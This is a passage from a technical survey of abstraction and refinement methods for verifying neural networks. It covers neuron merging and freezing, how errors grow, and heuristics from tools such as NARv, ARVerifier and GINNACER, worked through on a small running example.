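The last sum is the inherited error. It contains absolute values because an inc neuron has only non-negative weights from inc neurons and non-positive weights from dec neurons. Raising an inc neuron and lowering a dec neuron therefore both increase the sum, so the inherited errors never cancel.

In an ordinary approximation, errors often partly cancel. Suppose a neuron has 50 incoming weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and every incoming value is off by 1. The weighted sum is typically off by about 0.7 if the errors have random signs, but by 5 if they all push the same way. Over five such layers, assuming no ReLU blocks the error, random errors shrink to about 0.18 and aligned errors grow to 3,125. The labels that guarantee soundness when neurons are merged also align the errors, so the errors grow as fast as the weights allow. This is one reason a pruned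 network can look almost unchanged on test data when an over-approximating network of the same size is useless.

ReLUs can reduce the excess. Suppose the output y of the running example feeds another neuron, ReLU(y − 10). At (1, 0) this neuron is 0 in the original network and 2 in the fully merged one, so the excess falls from 5 to 2. With a bias of −15 instead of −10, it would fall to 0. An outgoing weight of 3 would triple any excess that remains.

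The growth can be extreme in practice. A method by Boudardara and colleagues uses interval weights and can reduce the ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total. The reduction is sound, but Ladner and Althoff point out that the resulting output sets have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, which makes it impossible to verify the specifications.

### The verifier's own approximations

Many verifiers also replace the ReLUs of the network they are given with something looser. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, a common linear relaxation allows its value v to be anything that satisfies

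v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Relaxing the ReLUs turns the query into a linear program, but it adds to the error from the abstraction. For example, when the output is v2 − v1 − v3, merging the two dec neurons gives v2 − 2·ReLU(x1 − 3·x2) and raises the maximum from 10/3 to 11/3, or about 3.67. The relaxation then raises the maximum to 56/15, or about 3.73, because it lets v2 rise to 0.8·(4·x1 − x2 + 1).

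With a threshold of 3.7, the property therefore holds for both the abstract network and the original, but the relaxed query still has a solution, at (1, 1/3). This input doesn't violate the property even on the abstract network, so the verifier should treat the ReLUs more exactly rather than undo a merge. *MUC-G4* (2025), which describes a method for verifying compressed networks, notes that linear relaxation by itself can cause spurious counterexamples. Removing the relaxation from a neuron makes the query slower to solve, so the method does this only for selected neurons, giving priority to those that the relaxation probably overestimates most.

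A complete verifier such as Marabou eventually eliminates this kind of error by splitting into cases, so the error makes verification slower but not less precise. With an incomplete verifier, the error remains and precision is lost.

Merging can make the relaxation tighter or looser. The relaxation's line is above the ReLU by at most −l·u/(u − l). On the unit square, these maximum gaps are 0.67, 0.8 and 1.2 for v1, v2 and v3, which total 2.67. Merging v1 with v3 raises the total to 2.8, counting the merged neuron twice because its outgoing weight is 2. Merging all three lowers it to 2.4, but the tighter relaxation helps little because the fully merged network already has an excess of 5 at (1, 0).

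### When the loss matters

An over-approximating network A proves that N(x) ≤ c on P if its excess, A(x) − N(x), is at most c − N(x) at every x in P. The margin is the smallest value of c − N(x) over P, so an excess that never exceeds the margin doesn't prevent the proof. A larger excess may not prevent it either, if it occurs where N(x) is low.

The table compares three abstract versions of the running example for the property y ≤ 10, which has a margin of 3.

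| Input | N(x) | Room below 10 | Excess, all three merged | Excess, v1 and v3 merged | Excess, v1 and v3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The fully merged network fails at the first two inputs. It can be used to prove y ≤ 12 but not y ≤ 11.9, even though its largest excess, about 6.67 at (1, 2/3), is greater than the margin of 5 for y ≤ 12. The network with v1 and v3 merged can be used to prove y ≤ 8 but not y ≤ 7.5. Each network is the same at both of its thresholds, so it makes little sense to call an abstraction accurate or inaccurate without naming a property.

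An example in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* has a much larger excess. For an input x between 20 and 21, the original network returns 34·x, or 680 to 714. Merging its only two hidden neurons changes this to 70·x, or 1,400 to 1,470, so the abstract network can't be used to prove that the output stays below 800. The excess is 36·x, which varies only between 720 and 756. Such an excess is fairly easy to correct, because a tool that can prove a lower limit on it can raise the threshold for the abstract network by that amount. This would not help in the running example, where the excess falls to zero at (0, 1).

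For robustness queries, the margin depends on how clearly the network prefers the right label throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons in three MNIST classifiers and still verified all the images they tested, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.01. For a harder image, a handwritten 6, they plotted the bounds on the output scores for reduced networks of different sizes. The bounds tightened quickly as more neurons were kept, and the proof succeeded once 30% were kept. Most of the other 70% were apparently irrelevant to the proof, although removing them widened the bounds.

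Keeping more neurons does not guarantee a tighter result. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the output is the sum of four neurons, two equal to ReLU(x) and two equal to ReLU(4·x). Merging each identical pair leaves two neurons and the exact output, 10·x. Merging one neuron from each pair and keeping the other two leaves three neurons but gives 13·x. Similarly, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that when reduced networks return sets, the output set of a larger network need not lie inside that of a smaller one. It proves that the larger network's set does lie inside if that network merges only neurons that the smaller one also merges.

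### Why average error is a poor guide

Accuracy on test images, or the average difference between A and N on a sample, can rank abstract networks in the wrong order. Merging v1 and v3 causes an average excess of 0.36 over the unit square, and freezing them causes one of 2.69. But the frozen network is precise enough to prove y ≤ 7.5 and the merged one isn't, because only the inputs near (1, 0) matter for that property.

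The gap between typical and worst cases is wider in high dimensions. Suppose the difference between two networks depends linearly on 784 pixels, with weights of equal size w, and each pixel may change by up to δ. If the pixels change independently and at random, the difference typically changes by about 16·w·δ. If every pixel changes by δ in the least favourable direction, the difference changes by 784·w·δ, about 48 times as much. A proof has to cover this worst case, even though random sampling will practically never find it.

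Few papers measure the gap between abstract and original outputs directly. In *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) measured it for four networks: one of the ACAS Xu networks, an MNIST classifier, a network for monitoring machine sounds, and the last 16 layers of one that detects people in photographs. For each network, they chose a central input and drew boxes of different sizes around it. They then sampled 10,000 points on the surface of each box and recorded the largest gap. Both the max/min rule and interval weights led to extremely large gaps. Their own method, GINNACER, had gaps several orders of magnitude smaller with about the same number of ReLUs.

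A maximum over samples can only understate the true worst case, so the very large gaps are real, while the small ones are less certain. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages interval weights, because it used randomly merged pairs of neurons for that method. Manino and colleagues did not test whether more properties can be proved with the tighter networks.

GINNACER uses the same maximum over weights as the older methods but makes the excess zero at the chosen centre. It relies on the identity

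ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z

For every neuron that is active at the centre, the method uses the right-hand side, so that the remaining ReLU is inactive there. It then merges ReLUs only if the merged one is also inactive at the centre. All the ReLUs return 0 at that point, before and after merging, so merging changes nothing there. The values that the centre produces in one layer serve as the centre for the next, which keeps the whole network exact at that input. (Both older merging rules need non-negative inputs, and so does this one. Manino and colleagues therefore first replace each input x with the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).)

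In the running example with (1, 0) as the centre, all three neurons are active and can merge. The upper bound is

3·ReLU(3·x2 − x1) + 7·x1 − 6·x2

It needs only one ReLU, and its maximum on the unit square is 7, the same as the original's. The max/min rule, also with one ReLU, gave a maximum of 12. The result depends heavily on the centre, though. At (0, 1) all three neurons are inactive, and GINNACER produces 3·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) again.

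Manino and colleagues found that GINNACER was far tighter than the other two merging methods even at a distance from the centre, which they attribute to the alignment between layers. This fits the way errors grow, since a small excess in the early layers leaves less for later weights to multiply. But GINNACER's gaps are small only near the centre. It must also be exact there, which rules out many merges, so it can't shrink a network as far as the older methods can.

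The method also loses cancellation in later layers, where the incoming values are ranges, because it bounds ReLU(−z) and z separately. If v2 were in such a layer and both of its inputs could be anything from 0 to 1, the upper bounds would be 1 for ReLU(−z) and 4 for z, which add up to 5, although v2 never exceeds 4.

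## Choosing which neurons to merge and when to stop

A tool has to choose its merges before the verifier checks the merged network. The running example has only three possible first merges, but an ACAS Xu network whose neurons are each split four ways can have nearly 30,000 pairs with matching labels. Tools therefore use quick formulas to predict which merge will raise the output least.

A wrong prediction about which neurons to merge can slow verification, but it cannot make the tool prove a false property. Merging any neurons with the same labels gives an over-approximation, provided the incoming values are non-negative, so a bad choice only makes the abstract network coarser than necessary. The tool then gets more spurious counterexamples, has more merges to undo and may run out of time. Elboher and colleagues note that, since soundness doesn't depend on the choice, a tool may compare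 only a sample of the pairs. They didn't need to sample, because comparing all pairs took negligible time next to the verification queries.

### Comparing incoming weights

The 2020 method uses only the incoming weights:

1. For each pair of neurons j and k with the same layer and labels, compute |w(p,j) − w(p,k)| for every neuron p in the previous layer, and keep the largest value.
2. Merge the pair for which this largest difference is smallest.
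3. Repeat with the new network.

In the running example, the largest difference is 1 for v1 and v3, 2 for v2 and v3, and 3 for v1 and v2. The tool therefore merges v1 with v3, which is the best of the three choices.

The idea is that if two weights are close, their maximum is close to both. But the excess also depends on how many weights differ, because the differences add up over the inputs. Suppose there are 50 inputs, all equal to 1, and every neuron feeds the output directly with weight 1. The rule would merge a pair whose weights differ by 0.1 on every input, which can cause an excess of 5, rather than a pair whose weights differ by 0.2 on a single input, which can cause an excess of at most 0.2.

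It also leaves out the layer's depth and the outgoing weights, which multiply the excess. A difference of 0.1 counts the same in the first hidden layer as in the last, although an excess in an early layer has more layers to grow through.

### Choosing between a merge and a freeze

NARv can freeze neurons as well as merge them, so it has to compare the two operations. Liu and colleagues first estimate the typical value of each neuron as the midpoint of its range:

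V(j) = (ub(j) + lb(j)) / 2

The tool picks the neuron with the lowest V, on the assumption that it contributes least to the output. It then predicts the loss from freezing this neuron and from merging it with each possible partner, and carries out whichever option has the lowest predicted loss.

The predicted loss from freezing is the distance between the constant and the typical value:

L_freeze(j) = |constant − V(j)|

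Since the constant is one end of the range, this is always half the width of the range. The predicted loss from merging j and k into t is

L_merge(j,k) = R(j,t)·V(j) + R(k,t)·V(k)

where R(j,t) is the relative change in the incoming weights of j:

R(j,t) = Σ_p |w(p,t) − w(p,j)| / Σ_p |w(p,j)|

These formulas lead to the right choice for the earlier network 2·a + b, where freezing a was much better than merging it with b. Neuron a has the range [0, 2]. The predicted loss is therefore 1 for freezing it and about 2.36 for merging it, so NARv would freeze it.

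In the running example, v1 has the lowest typical value, 0.5. The predicted loss is 0.5 for freezing it, 0.37 for merging it with v3 and 0.67 for merging it with v2. NARv would therefore merge v1 with v3, which raises the maximum to 8, although freezing v1 would leave it at 7. As predicted, the merge is better on average, with a mean excess of 0.36 over the unit square compared with 0.92 for freezing. But the prediction is wrong for inputs near (1, 0), which determine whether a tight bound holds.

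Picking the neuron with the lowest value first can also miss good candidates. A neuron whose value always lies between 5 and 5.01 is almost constant, so freezing it would lose very little, but NARv would process it only after every neuron with a lower typical value. Like the 2020 rule, the formulas leave out the outgoing weights, so they rank a neuron with a small value as unimportant even if its outgoing weight is large.

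The algorithm as printed also handles ties badly, because it merges when the lowest predicted losses from merging and freezing are equal. For x between 0 and 1, the inc neurons ReLU(2·x − 2) and ReLU(−x) are always zero. Their typical values are therefore 0, and so are both predicted losses. Freezing them loses no precision, but merging them gives ReLU(2·x), and if both outgoing weights were 1, the output can rise by up to 4. Checking the freeze first would avoid this, and the actual program may already do so. Small regions make many neurons inactive, so such ties could be common in robustness queries.

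### Combining ranges, sampled values and weights

ARVerifier, the tool described in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, scores each pair by combining three measures:

- IS, the overlap of the two ranges divided by the length of the interval from their lowest to their highest point
- SVD, the sum of |v_j(x) − v_k(x)| over a set X of chosen inputs
- WD, the sum of |w(p,j) − w(p,k)| over all neurons p in the previous layer

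The similarity of two neurons in layer i is

NS = IS·2^i / (SVD·WD)

and the tool merges the pair with the highest similarity. WD corrects one weakness of the 2020 rule, because it counts every weight that differs. The factor 2^i favours merges in deeper layers. Doubling the score for each layer is only a rough allowance for the growth of errors, since the real growth depends on the weights.

The next table applies all three rules to the running example. For ARVerifier, X contains only (1, 0), and the hidden layer has i = 1.

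| Pair | Largest weight difference (2020 rule) | Predicted merge loss (NARv) | Similarity (ARVerifier) | Largest output after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, v3 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 8 |
| v2, v3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 9 |
| v1, v2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 10 |

All three rules select the best pair. NARv's formula ranks the other two pairs in the wrong order, but this has no effect here because NARv is limited to pairs that include v1.

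ARVerifier's formula is undefined in some cases that Yuehao Liu and colleagues do not discuss. If two neurons have the same values on every input in X, then SVD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. This happens whenever both neurons are inactive on all the chosen inputs, however different their weights are. If both are inactive on the whole region, their ranges have zero length and IS is 0/0. How a program handles these cases could affect many merges.

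Similar values are also weaker evidence for merging here than in *DeepAbstract*, because the max/min rule mixes weights from different neurons. For example, ReLU(3·x1 − 2·x2) and ReLU(2·x2 − x1) both equal 1 at (1, 1), but merging them gives ReLU(3·x1 + 2·x2), which equals 5 there. ARVerifier's weight term penalizes such a pair, but a very small SVD can outweigh it.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Abstraction for Efficient Formal Verification* (2021) ranks neurons by priority and uses a different abstraction for each of four kinds of merge. It reports much smaller networks than earlier methods produced, with little overestimation.

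### Merging everything or stopping early

The simplest stopping rule is to keep merging until no layer has two neurons with the same labels. Elboher and colleagues call this abstraction to saturation. It gives the smallest possible network and relies on refinement to restore any detail needed for the proof.

Their alternative, indicator-guided abstraction, starts with a finite set X of inputs from P. After every merge, the tool runs the abstract network on these inputs and stops as soon as one of them violates the property. Running a network on a few inputs takes very little time compared with verifying it.

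For the property y ≤ 10 in the running example, let X contain (1, 0). After the tool merges v1 with v3, the output at (1, 0) is 8, so the tool continues. After the second merge, the output is 12, so it stops. If it undoes the second merge, the network has two hidden neurons and a maximum output of 8, and the verifier proves the property without refinement. Full merging gives a network with a maximum output of 12, so verification fails and the network needs refinement.

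The algorithm as printed in the 2020 paper doesn't undo the last merge. It returns the network that has just failed, which in this example is the one that full merging produces. The first verification query is then certain to return SAT, because the tool already has an input that violates the property on that network. Undoing one merge, or passing the failing input directly to the refinement step, would avoid that query.

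The set X of sampled inputs only determines when merging stops, so a bad sample doesn't affect the proof's soundness. If X misses the inputs where the abstract network fails, the tool merges too many neurons and the verifier finds the failure later.

### Why the experiments disagree

Elboher and colleagues ran their tool with both stopping rules on ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 20 hours each. Full merging was almost always faster, although they had expected the sampled rule to be. They suggest that full merging needs more rounds of refinement, but that Marabou solves the coarse queries so easily that the total time is still lower.

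Liu and colleagues later ran the same tool on robustness queries for the ACAS Xu networks and found the opposite. They ran 900 queries for each input change δ, with a one-hour limit on each query.

| δ | Solved, sampled rule | Solved, full merging | Average seconds, sampled rule | Average seconds, full merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 892 | 884 | 629 | 1,373 |
| 0.02 | 815 | 731 | 1,185 | 1,980 |
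| 0.03 | 497 | 368 | 2,331 | 2,836 |
| 0.04 | 327 | 233 | 2,742 | 3,035 |

The averages appear to count each timeout as a full hour, which understates the differences in the lower rows. At δ = 0.01, where both versions solved nearly everything, full merging took more than twice as long.

The choice of queries is probably the main reason for the disagreement. The 2020 comparison used both safety properties and robustness queries but did not report their results separately. For their robustness queries, Elboher and colleagues chose inputs where the network's preferred advisory was far ahead of the runner-up, and asked only whether the runner-up could overtake it. With such large margins, even a very coarse network may be enough. With full merging and δ = 0.1, their tool solved 805 of 900 queries, and the abstract networks that settled them averaged only 104 neurons, including inputs and outputs.

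In the later experiment, full merging solved only 233 of 900 queries at δ = 0.04, even though a smaller δ makes a robustness property easier to satisfy. The tool settled these queries on networks averaging 684 hidden neurons, and at δ = 0.01 the average was 828. Full merging starts with at most 24 hidden neurons, so the tool had to undo hundreds of merges to reach an answer. Starting from a finer network makes sense if the proof will need one anyway.

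The two studies also measured time differently. Elboher and colleagues counted only the time Marabou spent solving queries, not the time spent undoing merges. This favours full merging, which has more merges to undo. Liu and colleagues report verification time without this restriction. Their shorter time limit also penalises a method that needs many rounds, and some of the queries that timed out after an hour might have finished within 20 hours.

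Different hardware is a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues used a server with two Xeon processors and 64 GB of memory, but within each study both stopping rules presumably ran on the same machine. A faster machine would have helped both rules, though it could change how many queries finished within the limit.

For robustness queries with a time limit of about an hour, the later results are the better guide because they cover 3,600 queries and the sampled rule led to more solved queries at every δ. Full merging is still reasonable when the margin is large. A tool could also estimate the margin first, for example by searching for inputs with a high output, and use the estimate to choose the stopping rule.

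### Finding better inputs to stop on

Random inputs can easily miss the part of P where merging does damage. In the running example, the fully merged network exceeds 10 on only one eighteenth of the unit square. Ten random inputs have a 44% chance of including a point from this part, and 40 have about a 90% chance. Regions with hundreds of input dimensions are usually much harder to cover.

ARVerifier instead collects inputs from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that searches for inputs a network gets wrong. It starts at a random point x_0 in P and repeats the step

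x_{t+1} = Π_P(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)))

L is a loss that rises as the network gets closer to violating the property, and α is the step size. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which to move each input coordinate, and Π_P moves the result back into the region P if it has left. All the points along the way go into X.

In the running example, L is the output y, and the search starts at (0.5, 0.5) with α = 0.25. Only v2 is active there, so y increases with x1 and decreases with x2. The first step leads to (0.75, 0.25) and the second to (1, 0), where the original network's output is largest. The tool can then reject the fully merged network using this input alone. A start at (0, 1) would fail because all three neurons are inactive there and the gradient is zero, so several random starts are safer than one.

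If the attack finds an input that violates the property on the original network, the query is SAT and no abstraction is necessary. Otherwise, the attack tends to find inputs where the original network is close to violating the property, so a small excess in the abstract network's output is enough to cause a violation. The abstract network may still violate the property first at another input, where the original output is lower but the excess is larger. Repeating the attack on the abstract network after some of the merges could find such inputs, but would take more computation.

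Yuehao Liu and colleagues compared attack-generated inputs with random ones on two MNIST classifiers, with four and six layers of 256 neurons. They used 25 images and pixel changes of 0.02 and 0.05, and solved the queries with VeriNet, a complete verifier. ARVerifier was faster with the attack-generated inputs in most cases, but the times appear only in scatter plots, without totals, so the size of the gain is unclear. ARVerifier also uses these inputs to calculate SVD, so the test doesn't show whether they helped it choose better pairs, stop at a better time, or both.

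A comparison with NARv, which used random inputs, is consistent with this. With VeriNet and a 30-minute limit, ARVerifier solved 315 of 336 queries and NARv solved 306. The difference came entirely from the classifiers with four and six layers. On ACAS Xu and a classifier with two layers, both tools solved every query and NARv was slightly faster. The tools also select pairs and undo merges differently, and only NARv can freeze neurons, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

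Both tools stopped merging early. ARVerifier's first abstract networks had between 89% and 109% as many neurons as the original hidden layers, and NARv's had between 90% and 111%. Splitting neurons into inc and dec copies can double the number of neurons, so much of the merging only offset that increase.

One reason may be that the tools stop at the first merge that breaks a sampled input, even if many harmless merges remain. A tool could undo the failed merge, exclude that pair and try the next one. This would require more comparisons and more runs of the abstract network, but both take little time compared with a verification query.

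## Testing a counterexample and undoing merges

Both stopping rules can leave an abstract network A that is too coarse. The verifier then finds an input where A exceeds the threshold c, and the tool checks whether this input also violates the property on the original network N. If it doesn't, the tool must choose which part of the reduction to undo.

### The loop

Elboher and colleagues set out the procedure in 2020, and later merging tools follow the same steps:

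1. Build A from N.
2. Verify A. If the query is UNSAT, report that the property holds and stop.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample x and compute N(x).
4. If N(x) > c, report x as a real counterexample and stop.
5. If N(x) ≤ c, undo part of the reduction and go back to step 2.

Step 3 takes almost no time compared with a verification query. (If the tool has shifted the inputs, it must shift x back first.)

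For the property y ≤ 10 in the running example, the fully merged network A has the counterexample (1, 0), which is spurious because A gives 12 there and N gives only 7. If the tool separates v1 from the other two neurons, A becomes v1 + 2·ReLU(4·x1 − x2). Its maximum is 9, so the second query is UNSAT, which proves the property.

The loop can also refute a false property, but a coarse network gives little guidance about where the real violations are. With the threshold lowered to 6, the fully merged network exceeds it on 37.5% of the unit square and the original on only 1.2%. A random input that violates the property on the merged network has about a 3% chance of violating it on the original. After the tool splits off v1, the chance rises to about 8%. Verifiers don't choose inputs at random, but attacking the original network is often a quicker way to find a violation.

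### Why the loop ends and what it can cost

The loop ends because all the merging happens before the first query and every refinement undoes at least one merge. After finitely many refinements, A computes the same function as N, so any counterexample is real. This assumes the verifier is complete and finishes every query.

The worst case is much slower than verifying N directly. If the four-way split turns the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network into 1,200, and merging reduces these to 24, there are 1,176 merges to undo. A tool that undoes one merge per round could run 1,176 queries without reaching a verdict. It would then have to solve the original problem on a network with four times as many hidden neurons as N.

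The time added by failed queries depends on how quickly the solving time grows as neurons are restored. If each restored neuron multiplies the solving time by r, the failed queries together take at most 1/(r − 1) times as long as the final query. For r = 2 they take no longer than the final query, but for r = 1.02 they can take 50 times as long. Two later methods try to reduce this time. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* adjusts the query's threshold, and the residual reasoning method of Elboher and colleagues reuses parts of earlier searches.

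A tool could also return to the original, unsplit network once A has more neurons than N, but this may be too early. In the 2020 experiments on ACAS Xu safety properties, the abstract networks that settled a query averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the original (both including inputs and outputs). The abstract networks were still much easier to verify, presumably because many of the original neurons remained merged.

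### Choosing which neuron to split off

The 2020 method takes one original neuron v out of its group, which the merged neuron v̄ represents. For each incoming edge from a neuron p, it computes

|w(p,v) − w̄(p,v̄)| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|

where x is the spurious counterexample and w̄ denotes the weights of A. The score of v is the largest of these products, and the tool splits off the neuron with the highest score. The first factor shows how much merging changed the weight, and the second how much it changed the neuron's value at x.

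In the fully merged running example, the merged neuron has weights 4 and −1 and equals 4 at (1, 0). Neuron v1 has weights 1 and −2 and equals 1 there, so its largest weight difference and its value difference from the merged neuron are both 3, and its score is 3·3 = 9. Neuron v3 has a score of 2·2 = 4, and v2 has a score of 0.

ARVerifier, the tool from *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, uses a different score for a neuron in layer i:

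R(v) = Σ_p |v̄_p(x)·(w̄(p,v̄) − w(p,v))| · Σ_q |w̄(v̄,q) − w(v,q)| / 2^i

The first sum multiplies each weight difference by the incoming value at x, so a difference adds nothing to the sum if that value is zero. The second sum compares the outgoing weights. Dividing by 2^i favours neurons in early layers, just as the tool's merging rule favours merges in late layers.

| Neuron split off | 2020 score | ARVerifier score | Largest output afterwards |
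|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| v2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| v3 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Both rules choose v1, which is enough to prove y ≤ 10. Splitting off v2 would have lowered the maximum further, but both rules give it a score of zero because the merged neuron has the same weights as v2, so merging hasn't changed its value. Merging has changed the values of v1 and v3, since the larger weights of v2 replaced theirs. Without v2, the merged weights fall from 4 and −1 to 2 and −2.

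This weakness can lead to many extra splits in large groups. Suppose 50 inc neurons read a single input equal to 1 and feed the output with weight 1. One has an incoming weight of 4 and the others have an incoming weight of 1. The original output is 53, and the merged network returns 50·4 = 200. Splitting off the neuron with weight 4 would bring the output down to 53 in one step. But its score is zero under both rules, so they split off the others one by one, and each split lowers the output by only 3. It takes 47 splits to get below a threshold of 60.

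A more direct method is to try every split and run each resulting network on x. Chau and colleagues propose such a look-ahead rule for their tool LiNNA, and the same idea works for merged neurons. In both examples, the rule would choose the right neuron immediately. It needs one network run per candidate, which is little work compared with a verification query, at least for networks of this size.

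ARVerifier's treatment of outgoing weights is also questionable. A merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the outgoing weights in its group, so the difference w̄(v̄,q) − w(v,q) is the total outgoing weight of the other neurons in the group. A neuron with a large outgoing weight therefore gets a low score. For example, let three inc neurons receive an input of 1 with weights 1, 2 and 4, and let their outgoing weights be 1, 10 and 1. The original output is 25 and the merged output is 48. ARVerifier's rule splits off the first neuron, which lowers the output to 45. Splitting off the second instead would lower it to 28, and the third to 26.

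### Reversing whole steps

Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, reverses the steps it used to build A. Its Split operation separates the two neurons that a merge joined, either of which may itself be a merged neuron. Its Recover operation restores a frozen neuron's incoming weights and bias.

This can avoid the problem with dominant neurons. If the tool merged v1 with v3 and then added v2, reversing the last merge removes v2 and lowers the maximum to 8. In the example with 50 neurons, a tool that merged the 49 identical neurons first would need to reverse only one merge.

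When several steps are available, NARv chooses the one with the highest predicted profit at x:

- for a freeze, |v(x) − constant|
- for a merge, |Σ_k v_k(x) − v̄(x)|, where the v_k are the original neurons in the merged group

The formula for a freeze leaves out the outgoing weight but is still sensible. If v1 is frozen at 1, for example, its profit is 0 at (1, 0), where its true value is 1, and 1 at (0, 1), where its true value is 0.

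The formula for a merge looks wrong as printed, because it compares the sum of the original values with a single copy of the merged value. If two identical neurons both equal 10, their merged neuron also equals 10 and causes no error, but the formula gives a profit of |20 − 10| = 10. The neurons ReLU(x1) and ReLU(3·x2) equal 1 and 3 at (1, 1), and merging them gives ReLU(x1 + 3·x2), which equals 4. With outgoing weights of 1, this merge raises the output from 4 to 8, but the formula gives a profit of |4 − 4| = 0. The algorithm selects only steps with a positive profit, so it would never reverse this merge. Multiplying the merged value by the number of neurons in the group would fix both cases, and the actual program may already do this.

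### When one split is not enough

Elboher and colleagues point out that a single split may not remove the counterexample. If the property in the running example is y ≤ 8.5, splitting off v1 lowers the output at (1, 0) from 12 to 9, which still violates the property. Their loop, as printed, then calls the verifier again, although this query is certain to return SAT.

NARv instead keeps undoing steps until A(x) ≤ c, and only then calls the verifier. The check takes one run of A after each step.

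Removing one counterexample may leave others nearby. Suppose that, for y ≤ 8.5, the verifier first returned (1, 0.2), where A gives 11.4 and N gives 5.8. Splitting off v1 lowers A to 8.2 at this input, so the tool stops refining. But A still reaches 9 at (1, 0), so the next query fails too. The number of rounds the loop needs therefore depends partly on which counterexamples the verifier returns.

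### Why the order of undoing matters

The order in which a tool merges adjacent layers affects the weights of A, and therefore refinement too. In the earlier two-layer example, r1 and r2 both equal x and the output is s1 + s2. The edges from r1 to s1 and s2 have weights 1 and 3, and those from r2 have weights 4 and 2. Merging the earlier layer first leaves a single edge of weight 5, and A returns the exact output, 10·x.

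Now suppose the tool splits r1 from r2 but leaves s1 and s2 merged. The edge from r1 to the merged neuron gets the weight max{1, 3} = 3, and the edge from r2 gets max{4, 2} = 4. Together they contribute 7·x, and the output rises to 14·x. The refined network has more neurons than before but is less precise.

The 2020 paper rules this out with a lemma that a refined network A′ always satisfies N(x) ≤ A′(x) ≤ A(x). The second inequality relies on the claim that the grouping alone determines the weights, which isn't true across adjacent layers.

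The first inequality still holds if the tool recomputes the weights from the original network, so the loop remains sound. The loop also still ends, because each split adds a neuron. But a round can make A worse, and a counterexample the tool already removed can come back.

Reusing old weights without recomputing them would be more dangerous. If the tool restored the old weights from r1 and r2 to s1, which are 1 and 4, they would be too small because the merged neuron also represents s2. For r1 = 1 and r2 = 0, the abstract network would return 2, while the original returns 4.

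For inc neurons, the weight of an edge from a group S to a group T in the next layer is

- max over t in T of Σ_{p in S} w(p,t), if the tool merges the earlier layer first
- Σ_{p in S} max over t in T of w(p,t), if it merges the later layer first

With the second formula, no split can raise the output. Splitting T takes the maximum over fewer weights, and splitting S only divides a sum into two parts. With the first formula, splitting S can replace one maximum by the sum of two larger ones, unless T is a single neuron. (For dec neurons, minima replace maxima and the same reasoning applies.)

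A tool can either compute the weights from the back and undo merges in any order, or compute them from the front, which gives a tighter network, and undo merges in the later layers first.

Freezing causes a similar problem. In the earlier example with r1 = ReLU(x), r2 = ReLU(1 − x) and the output s = ReLU(r1 + r2), merging r1 with r2 and freezing s at 1 gives the exact output. If the tool recovers s while r1 and r2 stay merged, the output rises to 2·(x + 1), between 2 and 4.

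### NARv's dependency graph

Liu and colleagues prevent such rises by recording which steps depend on which. They first put the steps into the order that justifies freezing with the original bounds: all freezes from the last hidden layer to the first, then all merges in the order in which they took place. In this sequence,

- every step depends on all earlier freezes in later layers of the network
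- a merge also depends on the merges that produced its two neurons and on all earlier merges in the two adjacent layers

In the resulting graph, each step is a node with an arrow to every step it depends on. NARv may undo a step only if no other step depends on it. By NARv's theorem, undoing such a step always gives N(x) ≤ A′(x) ≤ A(x) for x in P, the same restriction that applies to freezing. In the example with s frozen at 1, the merge of r1 and r2 depends on the freeze, so NARv has to undo the merge before the freeze.

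For merges in adjacent layers, the rule means undoing the most recent one first. Merges in layers that aren't adjacent are independent of each other, as are merges of separate groups in the same layer. But if a tool alternates between two adjacent layers, each merge depends on the one before it, so the tool can undo only the latest. If the first of 100 such merges is the only one causing a problem, the tool has to undo the other 99 to reach it.

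The graph also rules out some steps that would be safe and useful. Suppose NARv merges s1 with s2 first and r1 with r2 second, so A returns 14·x. Under the graph, NARv can undo only the merge of r1 and r2. This gives the weights 3 and 4, so the output stays at 14·x. Undoing the merge of s1 and s2 first would give two edges of weight 5 and the exact output, 10·x.

The ARVerifier paper criticises the graph for limiting the choice of refinements. Its own tool restores individual neurons, and the paper states without proof that restoring them never raises the output. The example with r1 and r2 shows that whether this is true depends on how the program computes the weights. Preferring merges in deeper layers, as ARVerifier does, helps only if the program keeps to that order throughout.

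NARv still found small networks despite this restriction. On the ACAS Xu robustness queries that it solved, its final networks had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons on average, compared with 300 in the originals. The 2020 tool, which has no such restriction, ended with between 684 and 887. But NARv also freezes neurons and begins with a two-way split, so we can't tell from these figures how much the graph alone affects network size.

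### Refining a network with an error bound

LiNNA replaces neurons with weighted sums of others, and it can restore them in any order. To restore neuron i, it gives the neuron back its outgoing weights and subtracts α_j·w(i,q) from the weight between each basis neuron j and each neuron q in the next layer. It also records what each replacement added to each weight, so it can adjust the incoming weights of neuron i if the previous layer has changed. This works because replacements only add to the weights, so LiNNA can subtract what it added. Subtraction can't undo a merge that takes the maximum of two weights, because the maximum discards the smaller one.

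In the running example, replacing v3 gave (17/7)·v1 + (8/7)·v2. Restoring v3 subtracts 10/7 from the weight on v1 and 1/7 from the weight on v2, which gives v1 + v2 + v3.

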